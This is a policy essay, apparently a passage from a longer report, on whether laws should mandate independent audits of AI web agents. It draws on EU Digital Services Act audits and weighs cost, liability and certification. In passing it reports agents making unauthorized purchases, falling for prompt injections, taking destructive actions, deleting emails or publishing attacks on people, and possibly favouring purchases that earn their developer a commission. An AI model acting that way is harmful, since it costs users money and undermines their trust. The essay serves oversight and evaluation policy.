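Even supporters of outside assessment acknowledge that it is hard to do well. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. It adds that people disagree about the key risks and can't easily predict how an AI system will be used.

Web agents change quickly, which makes mandatory audits harder to design. OpenAI has retired two prompt injection tests that became too easy, and it trained Astra on one of its own benchmarks. If a law prescribed one fixed test, developers would soon learn to pass it, whether or not their agents became safer.

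A law could instead specify what to measure and let auditors write new test pages, keeping some secret. This would do more to prevent developers from training agents to pass the test than to keep audit results current. If an agent gets a new model four times a year, a yearly audit covers only one of the four versions. Requiring a new audit after every major change would fix this, but could quadruple the cost.

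A certificate can also make people less careful. A user who sees a seal of approval might save a payment card in the agent and stop reading its confirmation requests. A seal can even be a sign of a less trustworthy company, as with the privacy seals that TRUSTe sold to websites. Publishing an agent's error rates and a list of its failures would be more informative than a pass mark. Most shoppers wouldn't read them, but journalists, banks and rival developers would.

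### Records and explanations that don't exist yet

Goodman raises a more basic problem in her Tech Policy Press analysis of the AI AGENT Act. The bill depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, but she writes that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning aren't currently available. When several agents interact, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad result to the agent responsible. A mandate to audit such records could therefore require something developers can't supply.

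She replies that requiring audits prematurely can still work if government institutions can force the technology to advance. She cites congressional testimony by the policy researcher Helen Toner on how Congress could encourage better auditing methods and standards. She was also lead author on a 2024 federal report about how government could help build an independent auditing industry.

Many audits could rely on records that can already be kept. An investigator could settle the dispute over the $124 running shoes using records of the pages, clicks and approval request, without knowing why the agent ignored the pre-ticked box. Conflicts of interest are harder to detect, since a single biased purchase can look like an honest misjudgment. But an auditor can have the agent do the same task hundreds of times, with and without a commission for its developer, and see whether its choices change.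 That would reveal the bias without any explanation from the model. Goodman's objection therefore supports letting agents pass audits without explanations, but it is only a weak reason to postpone audits.

### Three rounds of audits under the Digital Services Act

Independent AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The EU already has a similar system under its Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025).

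Reported compliance improved between the first round of audits in 2024 and the second in 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%. Compliance with the rule against manipulative interface design improved sharply, although auditors still found some manipulative designs. KPMG sells these audits, so it benefits if they look useful.

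Overall verdicts were much less informative. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received negative verdicts. If nearly every web agent failed its audit in the same way, the verdict wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

The drop in negative opinions could mean that platforms fixed problems or that auditors became more lenient. The audits of X, formerly Twitter, are a reason to take the second explanation seriously. In the first round, the consulting firm FTI gave X the only negative opinions that any platform received for how it assessed and reduced risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations and replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating. In the second round, X received no negative opinions on individual duties by KPMG's count, although its overall verdict was still negative because of the investigations.

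In the first round, other auditors had also withheld opinions, saying the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no legal basis for this and argues that duties under investigation deserve extra scrutiny. AliExpress was one of four platforms whose auditors gave no opinion on the platform's risk management. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

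Holznagel identifies three other weaknesses that an audit law for web agents could easily repeat:

- *Platforms defined the criteria.* EY's contract left Meta to interpret ambiguous terms. For example, Facebook treated users as frequent offenders only after seven infringements in a year. An agent's developer with the same freedom could decide that a $500 loss isn't serious.
- *Auditors did little hands-on testing.* They mostly checked policies and documents, and there was no sign that they had tested the platforms on a large scale.
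- *Accounting firms gave no opinion on how algorithms were designed or worked.* A web agent audited on those terms would go almost untested, because its main component is a language model.

The audits still had some value. They made internal definitions such as Facebook's public, and they were more useful on average than the platforms' own risk assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments*. FTI also showed that an auditor can maintain its criticism of a client. It has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row and rejected the company's reasons for not introducing site-wide age checks. Pornhub still hasn't introduced them, so a critical audit may achieve little unless a regulator acts on it.

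Better standards would help make audits credible. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) argues that without shared standards, the credibility of DSA audits depends on auditors consistently using transparent, evidence-based methods. For web agents, a law could define what counts as a serious error and require auditors to run the agent rather than rely only on documents.

OpenAI will soon have to hire an auditor under the DSA too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties cover ChatGPT's search function, but that it is unclear how far they extend to its chat function. It is even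 less certain that an auditor will test what ChatGPT does as an agent, such as whether it buys the right shoes for a user.

ChatGPT's first audit report may also take a while. Temu, a shopping platform designated in May 2024, had published no audit by December 2025. At that pace, ChatGPT's would appear in 2028. Vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data under the DSA, so they may find problems that the auditor misses.

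### Who can afford an audit

A fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. A $500,000 audit costs 5 cents per user for an agent with 10 million users, but $50 per user for one with 10,000. OpenAI could afford an audit that would put a small competitor out of business, so its support for a mandate doesn't show that the mandate would be cheap.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, supports compliance with the DSA but calls the burden "substantial" in Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act*. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion in the first round of audits, but had the highest share of them in the second. The change might reflect limited resources, a stricter audit or KPMG's way of counting, which applied one opinion on an article of the law to every duty in it.

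Mandatory audits also cost governments money. The Commission spent €50.11 million on enforcing the DSA in 2024, according to figures on EU Monitor, or about €2 million for each of the roughly 25 designated services. That spending covers investigations and other work as well as reviewing audits.

Running the tests may be a small part of an audit's cost. The software agent that looked for dark patterns on data brokers' websites cost about 52 cents per site. At that rate, 3,000 test runs would cost less than $1,600, though long shopping tasks could cost more. Most of the money would go on building test websites, reading logs and recruiting people to test confirmations. A government or industry group could pay for the test websites once and let every auditor use them, with new pages added regularly. Sharing the websites would help small developers more than large ones.

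### Liability, insurance and competition

Lawmakers could make developers pay for the harm their agents cause instead of inspecting the agents in advance. The Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Sends Letter to Congress to Stop Growing Threat of Tech-Enabled Scams* takes this approach to fraud, urging Congress to hold technology companies accountable when their products facilitate it. Liability has an advantage over audits because it applies to failures no test anticipated and leaves the developer, who knows the product best, to find the cheapest way to prevent them.

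American regulators may already have some of the power they need. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to what its autonomous agents do. But enforcement can change with the people in charge. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dissented in 2024 when the agency penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He warned that punishing a developer for other people's deception could discourage innovation.

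Liability also works poorly for small or hidden losses, which users rarely notice or sue over. An audit can find these losses by adding up results across many tasks.

Insurers could price the risk by charging higher premiums for error-prone agents. To set those premiums, they would need an error rate for each agent, and past claims are a poor guide to a product whose model changes every few months, so they would probably ask for something much like an audit. Insurers also prefer losses that happen independently, whereas one flaw in a popular agent could produce thousands of claims in a week. They might respond by capping or excluding the losses that users most need covered.

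Competition is central to the AI AGENT Act, which would let people bring their own agents to large platforms. In Tech Policy Press, Goodman compares this with a 1968 ruling that let Americans connect their own devices to the telephone network. That ruling led to more choice and innovation. But callers could hear whether a telephone worked, while shoppers can't see the products an agent passed over or the scams it narrowly avoided. Competition should therefore reduce obvious failures, such as ordering shoes in the wrong size, without much help from the law. It can reduce hidden failures only if someone publishes results that can be compared across agents.

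### Improving models and fallible people

Newer models are safer in several respects without any legal requirement. In OpenAI's tests, Astra made fewer unauthorized transactions than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted more prompt injections than Sol in tests by OpenAI and Gray Swan. If this continues, an audit law could take effect after developers have solved much of the problem.

But progress has been uneven. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more likely to take destructive actions than the older Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's agents asked for confirmation about as reliably in mid-2026 as when Operator launched. Most of the evidence of improvement comes from the developers' own tests, and an outside audit should confirm the results if the agents are as safe as those tests suggest.

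People make mistakes too. They fell for about a third of the dark patterns in two large benchmarks, and Americans lose an estimated $148 billion a year to online scams, according to the Consumer Federation of America page. An agent that falls for some scams might still protect a user who falls for more. Keeping agents off the market until they were flawless could leave such users worse off.

This is a good argument against requiring agents to be perfect, but their harms still need to be measured. Without a test that compares agents with people of different ages and experience, nobody can tell which users an agent protects. The comparison also has to include harms that people don't face when they shop for themselves, such as prompt injection.

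### Four designs compared

Lawmakers could require anything from a published self-test to an outside audit of every agent:

| Design | What it would catch | Cost | How developers could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published self-tests | Failures on tests the law specifies | Low, mostly staff time and computing | Run many tests and publish the best, or test a more careful version |
| Voluntary certification | Weaknesses in agents whose developers apply | Moderate, and only for applicants | Don't apply, or choose a lenient certifier |
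| Audits for agents that spend money or exceed a user threshold | Common errors, unwanted charges and repeated flaws in the riskiest agents | High per agent, but for few agents | Undercount users, split the product or leave the final click to the user |
| Audits for all | The same failures, including in small and specialized agents | Highest in total, and hardest on small developers | Move abroad, release only the software or buy a superficial audit |

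Having developers publish their own tests would be the quickest way to start, but developers would control what they include. Platforms' first risk assessments under the DSA contained too little about how design features shape risks and lacked solid data on safeguards, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*. A law could reduce this problem by specifying the tasks, the number of runs and the format, and by letting outsiders repeat a sample of the tests.

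Voluntary certification would mostly cover developers that expect to pass. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, Warner's draft bill would let the FTC remove a provider from its register but not stop platforms from using that provider's agents. Certification would have more effect if banks or large shops refused uncertified agents, because a careless developer would then lose business by not applying.

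If lawmakers require audits only above a threshold, much depends on where they set it. The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users would probably exclude even Meta's Muse, which has about 10 million users in the United States and Canada. The number of users also matters less when an agent can spend a lot. If an agent made an unwanted $15 charge on one task in 10,000, a $500,000 audit that led to a fix would pay for itself within a year at about 900,000 tasks a day. If the average loss were $227, as in the earlier example of bad purchases without a card limit, about 60,000 tasks a day would be enough.

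An audit requirement based only on spending would be easy to avoid. A developer could have the agent fill the basket and leave the user to click the order button, with the protection plan still in the basket. The rule would also miss an agent that deletes emails or publishes attacks on people but can't buy anything. Lawmakers could close both gaps by covering agents that prepare payments, send messages, publish posts or delete data.

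A rule requiring audits for all agents would in theory cover those agents too, but some have no developer that a regulator could easily hold to it. Anyone can download open-source agent software, connect it to a model and write its standing instructions. An audit of the software wouldn't have covered MJ Rathbun's personality file. Auditors would also have far more clients than they could test properly. The first DSA audits covered only 19 services, and most of those auditors still relied on paperwork.
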